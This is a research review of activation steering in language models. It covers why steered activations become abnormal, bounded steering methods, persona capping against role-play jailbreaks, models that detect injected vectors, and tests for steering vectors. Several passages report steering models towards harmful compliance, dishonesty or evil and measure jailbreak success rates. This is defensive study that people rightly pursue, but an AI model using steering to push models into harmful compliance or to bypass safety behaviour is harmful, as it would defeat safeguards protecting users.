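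This shows that steering along a straight line can change something it was not meant to change, but it does not show that later layers malfunctioned. Sarfati and colleagues describe steering the last layer's activations, which are then only normalised and converted to token scores (logits). If normalisation had changed nothing and the logits had followed the normal curves exactly, the halfway point would have been correct, because the average of (x − 300)² and (x − 700)² is (x − 500)² plus a constant. The extra width must therefore come from normalisation or from logits that depart from those curves.

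The model also produces a wide spread without steering. When the mean of a list switched from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight line may therefore pass close to activations that normally represent uncertainty.

A follow-up, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), gives stronger evidence. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer at layer 28 and another through the model's unsteered output probabilities. They then took 50 points between one answer and another, along either the activation curve or a straight line, and replaced the model's activation with each point in turn.

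To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they calculated the distance from each steered set of probabilities p to the nearest point q on the curve of unsteered outputs, as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). This is zero when the two are identical. They added up the distances along each path:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
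| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, tokens unrelated to days sometimes became more likely than any day. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre, well away from every day.

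Losing information from the prompt can't explain this difference, because both methods replace the whole activation and so discard the same information. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The resulting paths resembled the curve more than the straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters). They searched only the 32 directions in which the activations varied most, which probably made a resemblance more likely.

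These experiments show that unusual activations alone can cause unnatural outputs. But weekdays and ages have a known order, and each test moved between two known points. Someone steering for formality usually has no known order to follow and often pushes activations well beyond those of the formal examples, so extending the result to broad traits like formality is an inference.

### Moving steered activations back

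Luo and colleagues tested broader traits by correcting steered activations. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise, on one billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. To correct a steered activation, they rescaled its numbers to the usual range, mixed it with noise, and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps:

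noisy activation = 0.5 × steered activation + 0.5 × noise

The noise hides fine details, and the diffusion model replaces them with values typical of ordinary activations. Much of the change made by steering survives because it is too large for the noise to hide.

The generated activations were close to real ones but not identical. Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 of each using the Fréchet distance, which depends on the averages and spreads of the two sets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. The correction also does a little damage, since applying it to unsteered activations raised the model's loss on web text by 0.05.

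The researchers then compared steering with and without the correction over a range of coefficients. They used 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into parts), persona vectors for three traits, and difference-of-means vectors for positive and negative sentiment. In each case, text generated with the correction expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the activation. In Llama 1B, diffusion models trained with more computing power also gave better results.

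With difference-of-means vectors for positive sentiment, corrected steering at a relative strength of 1.6 was as fluent as uncorrected steering at 1.2. Given the words "as a young child," the model without the correction repeated that it had been a very good student, while with the correction it wrote about its fascination with a story. Under strong steering, the correction only partly restored fluency. Luo and colleagues found that the persona vector for evil had a fluency of 34 out of 100 both at a coefficient of 2 without the correction and at 3 with it.

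The diffusion model's correction must do more than weaken the steering uniformly, because the comparison already includes uncorrected steering at lower coefficients, which would also give the prompt more influence. The correction may help by making the activation more ordinary, or by weakening the vector more at some tokens than at others, which a single coefficient can't do. A useful control would adjust the coefficient at each token to match the corrected activation's position along the steering vector, and change nothing else.

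### Equal pushes in different directions

If drowning out the prompt were the whole explanation, two vectors that turn an activation by the same angle would do about the same damage. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how activations near the end of six models responded to such turns. They rotated early activations without changing their length:

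rotated activation = cos(θ) · h + sin(θ) · length of h · d

where θ is the angle and d is a direction of length one at right angles to h. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for wealth and gender changed the later activations more than random directions did at the same angle. When the researchers measured changes in the output probabilities instead, the most sensitive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive.

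Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested mixtures of two directions. If a model responds only to the overall size of a disturbance, an even mixture of two directions to which it is equally sensitive should have the same effect as either one alone. This held for random directions. For directions made from contrasting prompts, the fitted formula implies that an even mixture must be about 5% larger to have the same effect. The difference is small, but they found it in all six models and interpret it as a sign that models suppress disturbances that don't match a meaningful concept.

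A strong response to a gender vector may only mean that the vector works, so these results don't measure damage. Older work by Gurnee (2024), described in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), comes closer to doing so. Gurnee replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. Although the reconstructions are meant to preserve what matters in the activations, they changed the model's predictions more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction did.

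Even a small part of a steering vector can be disruptive. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looks for directions in which a tiny change to the vector causes large and erratic changes in behaviour. The vector's component along these directions had only 1% to 5% of its squared length, or about 10% to 22% of its length. Steering with this component alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs. Removing it barely changed the vector but typically reduced the sensitivity of the vector's effect, as measured by curvature, to about a quarter.

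Direction matters as well as length, so overwhelming the prompt can't be the only cause of trouble. But a direction the model is sensitive to isn't necessarily an unusual one, and none of these experiments measured both sensitivity and unusualness. Researchers could separate the explanations by steering with many vectors at the same relative strength, measuring how unusual each resulting activation is, and checking whether the most unusual ones produce the least coherent text.

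Random vectors are a useful control, but they aren't always neutral. *Steering the Language Axis* found that random vectors usually changed the output language much less than real language vectors of the same length, but they shifted the output of some larger Qwen models substantially from Chinese to English. A model whose activations are disturbed may fall back on a common behaviour, which a researcher could mistake for the effect of the vector.

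In three small models, Mishra and colleagues looked for the tokens whose ordinary activations were nearest to each steered activation. Even at high steering coefficients, these were mostly the tokens of the original prompt. The prompt can therefore still be recovered from the steered activations, but this doesn't show that the model can still use it. Adding a vector moves the activation away from nearly all the candidate tokens' activations by a similar amount, so the original tokens can stay nearest even when normalisation has made the differences between prompts too small for later layers to use well.

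### Whether small pushes can be abnormal

A short vector can produce an unusual activation if it points in a direction in which ordinary activations hardly vary. In the example with spreads of 5 and 0.5, adding 2 to the first number shifts the activation by 0.4 spreads, while adding 2 to the second shifts it by 4. A difference-of-means vector is less likely to cause this problem at small coefficients because it points from one group of ordinary activations to another. It can still have a small component in a direction in which activations hardly vary.

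Small changes to activations can also be effective without being abnormal. "How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence" copied activations between runs at two neighbouring tokens. At both tokens, the original and replacement activations had a cosine similarity of 0.999. Copying at one token restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, and copying at the other restored none. The changes in direction were about equally small, so the effect depended on what the activation contained at that position.

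### Models that notice steering

Some models can report that a researcher has added a vector to their activations, which might suggest that they detect something abnormal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open models detected added vectors at moderate rates and never reported one when there was none. The ability came from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and base models lacked the mechanism behind it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect a vector even when they write nothing while it is active, which rules out the possibility that they notice it only by reading their own strange output.

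Models seem to detect steering by recognising particular directions in their activations. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect steering, and the best detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training and named the concept for 71.2%. The models detected vectors made by other methods only if they pointed in similar directions to those in training. If the models had learned to detect abnormal activations in general, they should have detected the others too. Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it, and the fine-tuned models were consistently easier to steer than the originals.

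*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models off topic. Only Llama 3.3 70B often interrupted its answer with phrases such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. A control experiment that supplied the beginning of the answer showed that the text itself largely triggered these corrections, so they are weak evidence that the model could detect an abnormal activation.

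## Methods that limit how far steering moves an activation

A fixed coefficient adds the same amount of the steering vector to every token's activation, even one that already shows the trait strongly. Several newer methods try to avoid the damage this causes. Some choose a coefficient for each token so that the steered activation stays near examples of the trait, some move only the activations below a threshold, and one adds the vector to a few small parts of the model. These methods often do better than a fixed coefficient, but some of the comparisons were biased towards the new method, and a threshold set on one kind of text can be wrong for another.

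### Staying near examples of the behaviour

Vogels, Wong and colleagues choose the largest steering coefficient that keeps the steered activation within the normal range for prompts on which the model shows the behaviour (*In-Distribution Steering*, 2025). They sort prompts by whether the model shows the behaviour, record the activation at each prompt's last token, and use the difference between the two groups' means as the steering vector. The limit is a scaled distance from the mean of the activations with the behaviour, set so that 95% of those activations fall within it.

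While the model runs, the method solves this problem at each token and each steered layer:

α = the largest number for which the distance from h + αv to the target mean is within the limit

Squaring the distance turns this into a quadratic equation, so the software can calculate the answer directly.

Suppose activations with the behaviour have a mean of (4, 0) and a spread of 1 in both numbers, the limit is 2, and the steering vector is (1, 0):

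| Original activation | Coefficient chosen | Steered activation | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | (6, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 4 | (4, 3) | 3 |
| (10, 0) | −4 | (6, 0) | 2 |

From (0, 0), any coefficient between 2 and 6 would bring the activation inside the limit. The rule gives 6, which moves the activation past the mean to the far edge of the normal range. From (0, 3), no coefficient can bring the activation inside the limit, because the vector changes only the first number and the second is already 3 away from the mean. The rule then gives 4, which brings the activation as close as possible but still leaves it outside the limit. At (10, 0), the activation is already too far along the vector's direction, so the formula gives a negative coefficient that moves it back.

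The second case matters because the method still steers, and quite strongly, when it can't achieve what it was designed for. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) instead steers less on unusual prompts. Its method scores how poorly its examples cover a new prompt and compares that score with those of ordinary prompts. It weakens the steering if the score is above a chosen percentile, and doesn't steer at all if the new prompt scores worse than every ordinary one.

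An activation inside the limit may still be abnormal in ways the method doesn't check. Distances become less informative when activations have thousands of numbers, so Vogels and colleagues keep only the directions in which activations vary most, enough to cover 40% of the variation. The limit doesn't restrict movement in the other directions. The limit is also based on activations at the last tokens of prompts, but the method applies it to the tokens of the reply as well, where ordinary activations may differ.

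### Results against fixed coefficients

Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets. Five covered behaviours such as refusal and a preference for immediate rewards, one covered spam identification, and the last was MMLU. Each answer was a single token. A positive score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and a negative score is the share of wanted answers that it lost. For example, raising the share of wanted answers from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, and lowering it from 60% to 45% scores −0.25.

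The researchers also had the models write full answers on three datasets, with GPT-4.1 judging whether each answer showed the behaviour. These are averages over all the models and datasets:

| Measure | In-distribution steering | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, single-token answers | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Score, written answers | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity of written answers | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

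On single-token answers, in-distribution steering did better than the better of the two fixed coefficients in 29 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, tied in 4 and did worse in 9. Four of those 9 were on MMLU. In Qwen2.5 7B, in-distribution steering made 49% of the previously correct answers incorrect, while a fixed coefficient of 1 slightly improved accuracy. On refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, in-distribution steering scored −0.19, compared with 0.22 for both fixed coefficients.

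For written answers, the results were closest when the researchers steered the models towards complying with harmful requests. A coefficient of 1 did slightly or clearly better in three of the six models and gave lower perplexity in all six.

The new method also steered harder than the fixed coefficient, which weakens these results as evidence for setting the coefficient token by token. In Gemma 2 2B, its coefficient averaged between 0.12 and 0.33 over all layers and tokens, depending on the dataset, while the fixed coefficient of 1 came to 0.08 on the same measure. This difference in strength was smallest on harmful requests, where the fixed coefficient also did best. Vogels and colleagues tried no fixed coefficient above 1.5, so a stronger one might have come closer to the new method's results on the other datasets. Their method does have a practical advantage, since they used the same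 settings in every experiment and never tuned a coefficient for a particular model.

### A floor on one projection

Activation capping checks an activation along only one direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to keep chatbots from drifting out of their usual helpful character. To find the direction, they took a model's average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted its average activation when it played 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard and a consultant. The resulting direction separates the default assistant from other characters. Models moved away from the assistant end in emotional conversations and discussions of their own consciousness, and they were more likely to give harmful answers when far from that end.

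An activation's projection is its position along a direction v of length one, calculated as h·v. Capping raises any projection that is below a floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Despite its name, this version of capping sets a floor on the activation's projection onto v. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the floor is 5. The activation (5, 0) has a projection of 3, which is 2 too low, so capping adds 2v and gives (6.2, 1.6), which has a projection of exactly 5. The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

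Lu and colleagues chose the floor by comparing the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections from 912,000 responses, some in character and some not. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. The model's ordinary replies had an average projection close to that value, so capping probably makes small changes to many of them as well.

Capping had a useful effect only when the researchers applied it to several neighbouring layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tested these settings on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona and then made a harmful request. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. It did not reduce performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings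 slightly improved it.

Without capping, the attacks produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% cut roughly 26% to 35% would still succeed. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the floor using the same tests, so the result probably looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

They then replayed some longer conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed this, while the capped model recognised the signs of distress and suggested talking to other people. The replay kept the user's messages the same, so it doesn't show how a real user would have responded to the capped model's replies.

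Raising low projections to a floor can itself ruin the text, because the formula doesn't limit how far an activation moves. An activation with a projection of −50, for example, has to move by 55 to reach a floor of 5. Vogels and colleagues compared their method, in-distribution steering, with MERA, which in their version also raises low projections to a set level. They chose that level using the spam dataset and used the same level for the other datasets. When they steered towards complying with harmful requests, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B's answers was 27.5 with MERA and 5.4 with in-distribution steering. With MERA, Gemma 2 2B's answer to one request broke down into repetitions of "here" and "for the". A floor that suits one task and set of layers may therefore be far too high for another.

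### English thresholds in other languages

Lu and colleagues set their floors using English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, checked whether those floors would suit 30 other languages in Qwen3-32B. They translated the role-playing prompts and questions, recorded the model's activations when it answered as itself, and averaged them for each language. They then projected each average onto the English direction at the eight layers that Lu and colleagues capped.

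The English average was above the English floor, but the averages for the other 30 languages were all below it, and generally further below for languages with less text on the web. Capping with the English settings would therefore change the model's typical replies in all 30 languages, even if nothing was wrong with those replies. The changes would be largest in languages such as Swahili and Burmese.

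Yoo and colleagues did not run capping in these languages, so its effect on the replies is unknown. The extra push might make the replies safer, since it points towards the assistant, or it might make them less fluent. The prompts may also contain translation errors, because a language model translated them and no native speakers checked them.

The direction transfers between languages better than the floor does. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate direction for each language. Its cosine similarity with the English direction was 0.91 for Spanish but only 0.38 for Swahili, compared with 0.97 between two directions computed separately in English. Even so, the choice of direction made little difference when they steered with a coefficient instead of a floor. In nine languages, they combined a well-known role-playing jailbreak with 315 harmful requests. Steering towards the assistant reduced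 the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%, and at that strength the English direction did about as well as each language's own. When they steered away from the assistant, the language's own direction produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English one.

Activation length may explain part of this difference. In the middle layer of Qwen3-32B, the average length ranged from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese. Two activations that point the same way have projections in proportion to their lengths, so a projection of 50 in Chinese would correspond to about 33 in Greek. A floor of 40 would then change the Greek activation but not the Chinese one. Yoo and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their steering coefficients relative to each language's activation length. Dividing each projection by the activation's length before comparing it with a floor might help for the same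 reason. But length doesn't explain all of the difference, because Chinese activations are the longest and their average projection is still below the English floor.

### Moving only the activations on the wrong side

Two methods from April 2026 also use a threshold, but they move activations well beyond it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of honest answers from those of dishonest ones. The classifier provides both a steering direction v of length one and a boundary m between the two groups. Neither method changes a token whose projection is at or above the boundary. If the projection ρ is below it, the methods apply these changes:

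target projection: h ← h + (s − ρ)v

mirror projection: h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The target s is the average projection of the good examples plus α times their standard deviation. Target projection moves every low activation to this one position. Mirror projection with α = 1 reflects the activation across the boundary, and a higher α moves it further. If the boundary is 4 and the target is 7, the two methods give these results:

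| Original projection | After target projection | After mirror projection, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 7 | 18 |
| 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Target projection's weakness is that it gives a large push to activations that only just miss the boundary. Mirror projection barely moves those activations, but it has no upper limit on how far it moves others, so the activation that started furthest on the wrong side ends up furthest past the boundary.

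Neither method keeps activations close to the examples at the settings that worked best. Herbster and colleagues put the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer and 24 beyond the average compassionate one. Those standard deviations come from averages over whole responses, which vary less than individual tokens, so the same distances would be fewer standard deviations if measured on individual tokens. The mirror method needed an α of 3 or 4. Still, over the first 50 tokens of a response, both methods moved the average projection much less than a fixed coefficient did, about a third as far for honesty in Llama.

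In the main experiments, a hidden instruction told the model to be dishonest about its own mistakes or dismissive towards someone in distress, and steering had to counteract it. A judge model scored the trait and the coherence of the text separately, each from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives the trait score followed by coherence:

| Model and trait | No steering | Fixed coefficient | Target projection | Mirror projection |
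|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | 24, 94 | 75, 89 | 77, 87 | 62, 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | 25, 88 | 78, 87 | 75, 91 | 71, 95 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | 31, 94 | 80, 93 | 66, 92 | 54, 93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | 20, 91 | 71, 95 | 77, 95 | 78, 95 |

A well-chosen fixed coefficient was about as coherent as the new methods in three of the four rows, and in Qwen it restored much more honesty. The similar coherence is partly a result of the design, because Herbster and colleagues chose settings for each method that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a model with a good instruction. The new methods had a clearer advantage when the coefficient was too high. In Qwen, coherence collapsed at high fixed coefficients but held up with the two new methods across the whole range tested.

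Target and mirror projection also did better than a fixed coefficient in longer conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering in Llama, coherence declined only with the fixed coefficient. The share of four-word sequences that a reply repeated rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed coefficient, rose less with target projection, and stayed stable with mirror projection.

Much of the effect came from steering the prompt rather than the reply. Llama's honesty score was 77 when Herbster and colleagues applied target projection to every token, but 42 when they steered only the reply. The intervention seems to work largely by weakening the harmful instruction as the model processes it, so it may do less when the problem arises later in a conversation.

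A threshold can also reduce performance on unrelated tasks if ordinary text falls on the wrong side of it. On MMLU, which doesn't test honesty, steering Llama for honesty with target projection lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%, a slightly larger drop than with the fixed coefficient. Herbster and colleagues found that neutral prompts had projections around or below the honesty boundary, so the method pushed them all the way to the target. Mirror projection lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, because it makes small changes to activations near the boundary. In Qwen, neither method lowered MMLU accuracy by more than about 2.5 points for either trait.

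Herbster and colleagues later tested the methods on toxicity, a trait they had not used when developing them. All three methods made Llama's answers much less toxic. A judge then compared the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary requests, where a win rate of 50% for the steered model means no loss of quality. The win rate was only 6% with a fixed coefficient of 3, the setting that had worked best against toxicity, but stayed between 44% and 53% with the other two methods at every setting. The researchers steered three layers later in this comparison than in the toxicity test, so the 6% may not apply exactly to the layer where the fixed coefficient worked best.

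### Steering a few attention heads

Researchers can also limit which part of the model they steer. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, argue that adding a vector to the residual stream causes unnecessary damage because the stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed. The steering vector picks up some unrelated information, which a larger coefficient amplifies. They therefore looked for where the model first produces the trait being steered.

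One study computed difference-of-means vectors for six traits, including evil, humour and passion, at the input and output of every part of every layer. A trait's direction in the residual stream changed sharply after one attention layer, then stayed almost constant. The sharp change occurred at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Attention in a layer adds up the outputs of several heads, so Izawa and colleagues next measured how much each head contributes to the trait:

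score of a head = (the head's part of the trait vector) · (the trait vector for the whole attention layer)

Suppose three heads contribute (4, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (3, 2). Their scores are 14, 2 and −3. The first head supplies most of the trait, the second a little, and the third reduces it. In each model, the same three heads had high scores for all six traits. Izawa and colleagues then switched off the high-scoring heads in several layers while a prompt asked for the trait. The trait became much weaker, but coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed the same.

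Steering only these three heads usually gave a better trade-off between trait expression and coherence. The researchers tested each trait in two ways, adding it to a neutral model and removing it from a model whose prompt asked for it. They ranked five places to steer by the strongest effect each achieved while average coherence stayed at or above 80 out of 100. The three heads came first in 11 of the 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of the 12 in Llama. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads gave an average trait score of 60.7 at acceptable coherence, compared with 17.8 for steering at the end of the layer, the usual place.

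The method was outperformed when Izawa and colleagues used it to make Llama more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For hallucination, adding the vector to the residual stream just after attention scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for steering the three heads. These traits affect what an answer claims as well as how it sounds, so they may involve more of the model than style does.

Finding the heads may also be harder in other models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, similar heads were spread over several layers. In Gemma, the trait's direction also changed sharply more than once, so searching for a single turning point would not work.

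Steering only a few attention heads limits the directions in which steering can move an activation, but not the distance. Each head in Llama 3.1 8B outputs 128 numbers, so steering three heads can change the residual stream in at most 384 independent directions out of 4,096. The researcher still has to choose a steering coefficient, and a large enough one makes the text incoherent.

### What each method bounds

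These methods limit different things, and most leave something important unlimited:

| Method | What it bounds | What it leaves open | What it needs for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | The size of the push | Where the activation ends up | A coefficient and layer for each model and task |
| In-distribution steering | Distance from examples of the behaviour, where the vector can reach them | Directions the distance ignores, and activations it can't bring inside the limit | Prompts with and without the behaviour, and a percentile |
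| Activation capping | The lowest projection | The size of the push and all other directions | A large sample of projections, a percentile and a range of layers, probably for each language |
| Target projection | The position of corrected activations along one direction | The size of the push and all other directions | A classifier, a target and a layer |
| Mirror projection | Which tokens change | How far past the boundary they go | A classifier, a coefficient and a layer |
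| Selected heads | The location of the intervention | The size of the push | An analysis of every layer and head, and a coefficient |

Relative strength makes the size of the push easier to compare across models, but it doesn't show where the activation will end up. Some methods restore the activation's original length after steering. For example, if steering turns (3, 4) into (9, 4), rescaling the result to a length of 5 gives about (4.6, 2.0). This doesn't limit the angle, so a very large coefficient still turns the activation almost completely towards the steering vector. The next layer normalises its input anyway, so rescaling barely changes the values it works with. The main benefit comes later, because the outputs of the following layers are larger relative to the steered activation than they would be without rescaling.

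*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines this rescaling with a minimum and a maximum for the projection. The maximum prevents the overshoot that a minimum alone would allow when other steering has already pushed the activation too far. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* shows that adding a vector and then restoring the activation's original length is exactly the same as rotating the activation to a target score, provided the coefficient is chosen separately for each token to reach that target.

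Some of these methods could be combined. Izawa and colleagues describe choosing which heads to steer as complementary to adjusting the steering strength, but they did not test the two together. Jumle's gated memory turned steering on or off based on the conversation, and a similar rule could be applied before any of these methods. Luo and colleagues' diffusion model could be applied after them, since it corrects an activation using what is normal across all kinds of text rather than for one trait. Combining a prompt with moderate steering may make a strict limit less necessary, because the prompt already produces part of the effect.

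None of these limits guarantees that steering changes the behaviour in the intended direction. In-distribution steering lost nearly half of Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers on MMLU, using the same rule for setting coefficients that worked well elsewhere. On an anti-steerable input, an activation can be entirely normal for the trait and still make the wrong answer more likely. The limits also can't add a fact that the vector doesn't contain.

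The published tests don't show which method is safest, because each study used different models, traits and measures of damage. The choice of measure matters because one measure can miss damage that another detects. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B usually changed by less than half a percent even when steering had made the model's text incoherent. Perplexity, which Vogels and colleagues relied on to check the quality of their text, didn't reliably reveal the problem either. Herbster and colleagues found the reverse in Llama 3.3 70B, where honesty steering by target projection lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points while the judge still rated the steered answers 87 out of 100 for coherence.

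## How to test a steering vector before relying on it

A steering vector can fail because it is mostly noise, because its strength is wrong, because any vector of the same size would have the same effect, or because it damages something the user needs. The tests below catch these failures. Those that need the least compute come first, so that a bad vector can be rejected before a judge model scores hundreds of replies. The tests work best on prompts from the intended task, since the right strength can change from one task to another. Methods that limit how far steering moves an activation need the same tests.

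### Extract the vector again

A steering vector may depend heavily on which examples it was extracted from. To check, a user can extract vectors from different subsets of the data and measure their cosine similarity.

When bamdad steered Mistral 7B for formality, the score hardly changed in either direction. It started at 4.83 on what bamdad describes as a scale from 0 to 5, so it had little room to rise but plenty to fall. This result can't show whether the model resists steering, because the vector reversed between extractions. Vectors extracted again from 70% of the data had cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. Sentiment vectors extracted from the same model with the same share of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.95, and steering with sentiment worked.

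The Mistral formality vector, which the blogger calls noise, may capture a consistent difference between the example texts. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, and these cosines are large in magnitude. If they compare three extractions with one another, reversing one extraction makes every cosine positive. The extractions would then lie along roughly the same line, with one pointing the opposite way from the other two. Steering either way along that line barely changed formality, so the difference it represents may be something else.

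Overlapping subsets make a vector look more stable than it is. Two random subsets that each contain 90% of the examples share most of them, so their difference-of-means vectors would have a cosine of about 0.9 even if the examples had no direction in common. With 70% subsets, the cosine would be about 0.7. When bamdad made formality vectors from 90% subsets of 69 pairs of texts, agreement between the vectors was 0.97 in Qwen and 0.83 in Llama. With 70% subsets, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.64. Because bamdad used principal components instead of a difference of means, the 0.9 and 0.7 baselines don't apply exactly, but overlap probably raised the agreement in these tests too.

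Splitting the examples into two halves with none in common avoids the problem, because the expected cosine for pure noise is then zero. For a difference of means, if the halves agree with a cosine of c, two independent datasets of the full size should agree with a cosine of about

2c / (1 + c)

Agreement of 0.6 between halves therefore corresponds to about 0.75 for the full dataset.

This test suits vectors made by averaging. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same task from different random starting points had low cosine similarity. For trained vectors, comparing their effects on the model's answers makes more sense.

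A stable vector can still steer badly, and most of the unreliable vectors in Braun's thesis were stable. Another quick check is to compare the vector's length with the average length of the individual differences used to compute it. A relatively short vector suggests that those differences point in different directions.

### Sweep the strength and require coherent text

No simple measurement of a vector reliably gives the right coefficient, as Bas and Novak conclude, so a user has to try several strengths.

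Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step search for the steering coefficient. The first step is to find the largest coefficient that can be used before the model clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration include a few tokens taking most of the probability and different prompts producing nearly the same output. The second step is to choose, from the coefficients below that limit, the one that makes the model express the concept most often without exceeding a set loss of quality, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. The theory doesn't determine how much loss is acceptable, so the user has to decide.

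Subbiah and colleagues used a more specific rule for their writing preferences:

1. Try whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20, with five random questions for each combination.
2. Keep the combination with the highest average trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.
3. At the chosen layer, try steps of 0.1 up to 0.5 on either side of the chosen coefficient, and apply the same rule.
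4. Stop early if any combination reaches a trait score of 90 with coherence of at least 75.

The coherence floor rules out vectors that seem effective only because the text has broken down. In bamdad's experiments, steering Mistral at layer 2 produced an apparent formality gain of 15.6, far above any other result, but the text was repetitive. The gain also exceeded the scale's supposed maximum of 5, another sign that the score had stopped measuring formality.

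A steering setting can meet a minimum average coherence score of 75 and still produce some gibberish. If four replies score 95 and the fifth scores 0, the average is 76. A second minimum, for the share of replies that are coherent, would catch this.

Choosing the best of about 20 settings on a handful of questions also favours settings that were lucky on those questions. This kind of effect can be large. In their August 2026 audit of steerable concepts, Wu and colleagues picked out individual neurons that distinguished a concept well, with a d′ of about 6 on the examples used to choose them but only about 2 on new examples. To avoid this when tuning a vector, a user can choose the settings on some prompts and measure the vector's effect on others.

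The sweep should cover several layers as well as several strengths. In the audit, steering worked best about 80% of the way through the network in all five Qwen3 models, while the original fixed setting was two-thirds of the way through. If a stable vector has no effect at any reasonable layer or strength, the user has better grounds for thinking the model is resistant to it.

### Compare with random vectors and count changed answers

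A matched-norm random control, which is a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector, shows whether the steering effect depends on the vector's direction or only on its size. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used the same five controls for every question and subtracted each control's effect from the steering vector's effect.

Comparing a steering vector with five random vectors can reveal a large gap in effect, but five are too few for a strict comparison by rank. If the steering vector were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of the six about 17% of the time. With 19 random vectors, this would happen 5% of the time.

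A steering vector can outperform random vectors without representing the intended concept. In "What Does Activation Steering Control?", the average standardised advantage over random vectors was 4.94 with the original answer format and zero when the answers were reversed. The vectors apparently reflected the answer format instead of the meaning. Anyone testing with multiple-choice questions should therefore repeat the test with the answers swapped.

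Wu and colleagues added a control for specificity. If the target concept is Paris and the control concept is Tokyo, the Paris vector must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo vector must do the reverse, and random vectors must do neither. In the audit, a concept counted as steerable only if it passed all three checks.

Steering can have a large average effect even when many concepts fail. It changed the log-probability difference by an average of 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B and 5.5 in Mistral Small 24B, but only 54% of concepts passed in Gemma, compared with 92% in Mistral. Both models had the same limited search over layers and strengths.

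Even a concept that passes the audit may not change what the model writes, because the audit measures probabilities. A simple additional test is to count the answers that change, which is how Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell that a vector sized for Qwen had hardly steered Gemma. The count should separate changes in the intended direction from changes in the opposite one. If a vector meant to increase formality makes 60 of 200 replies more formal and 45 less formal, it is very unreliable despite the net gain of 15.

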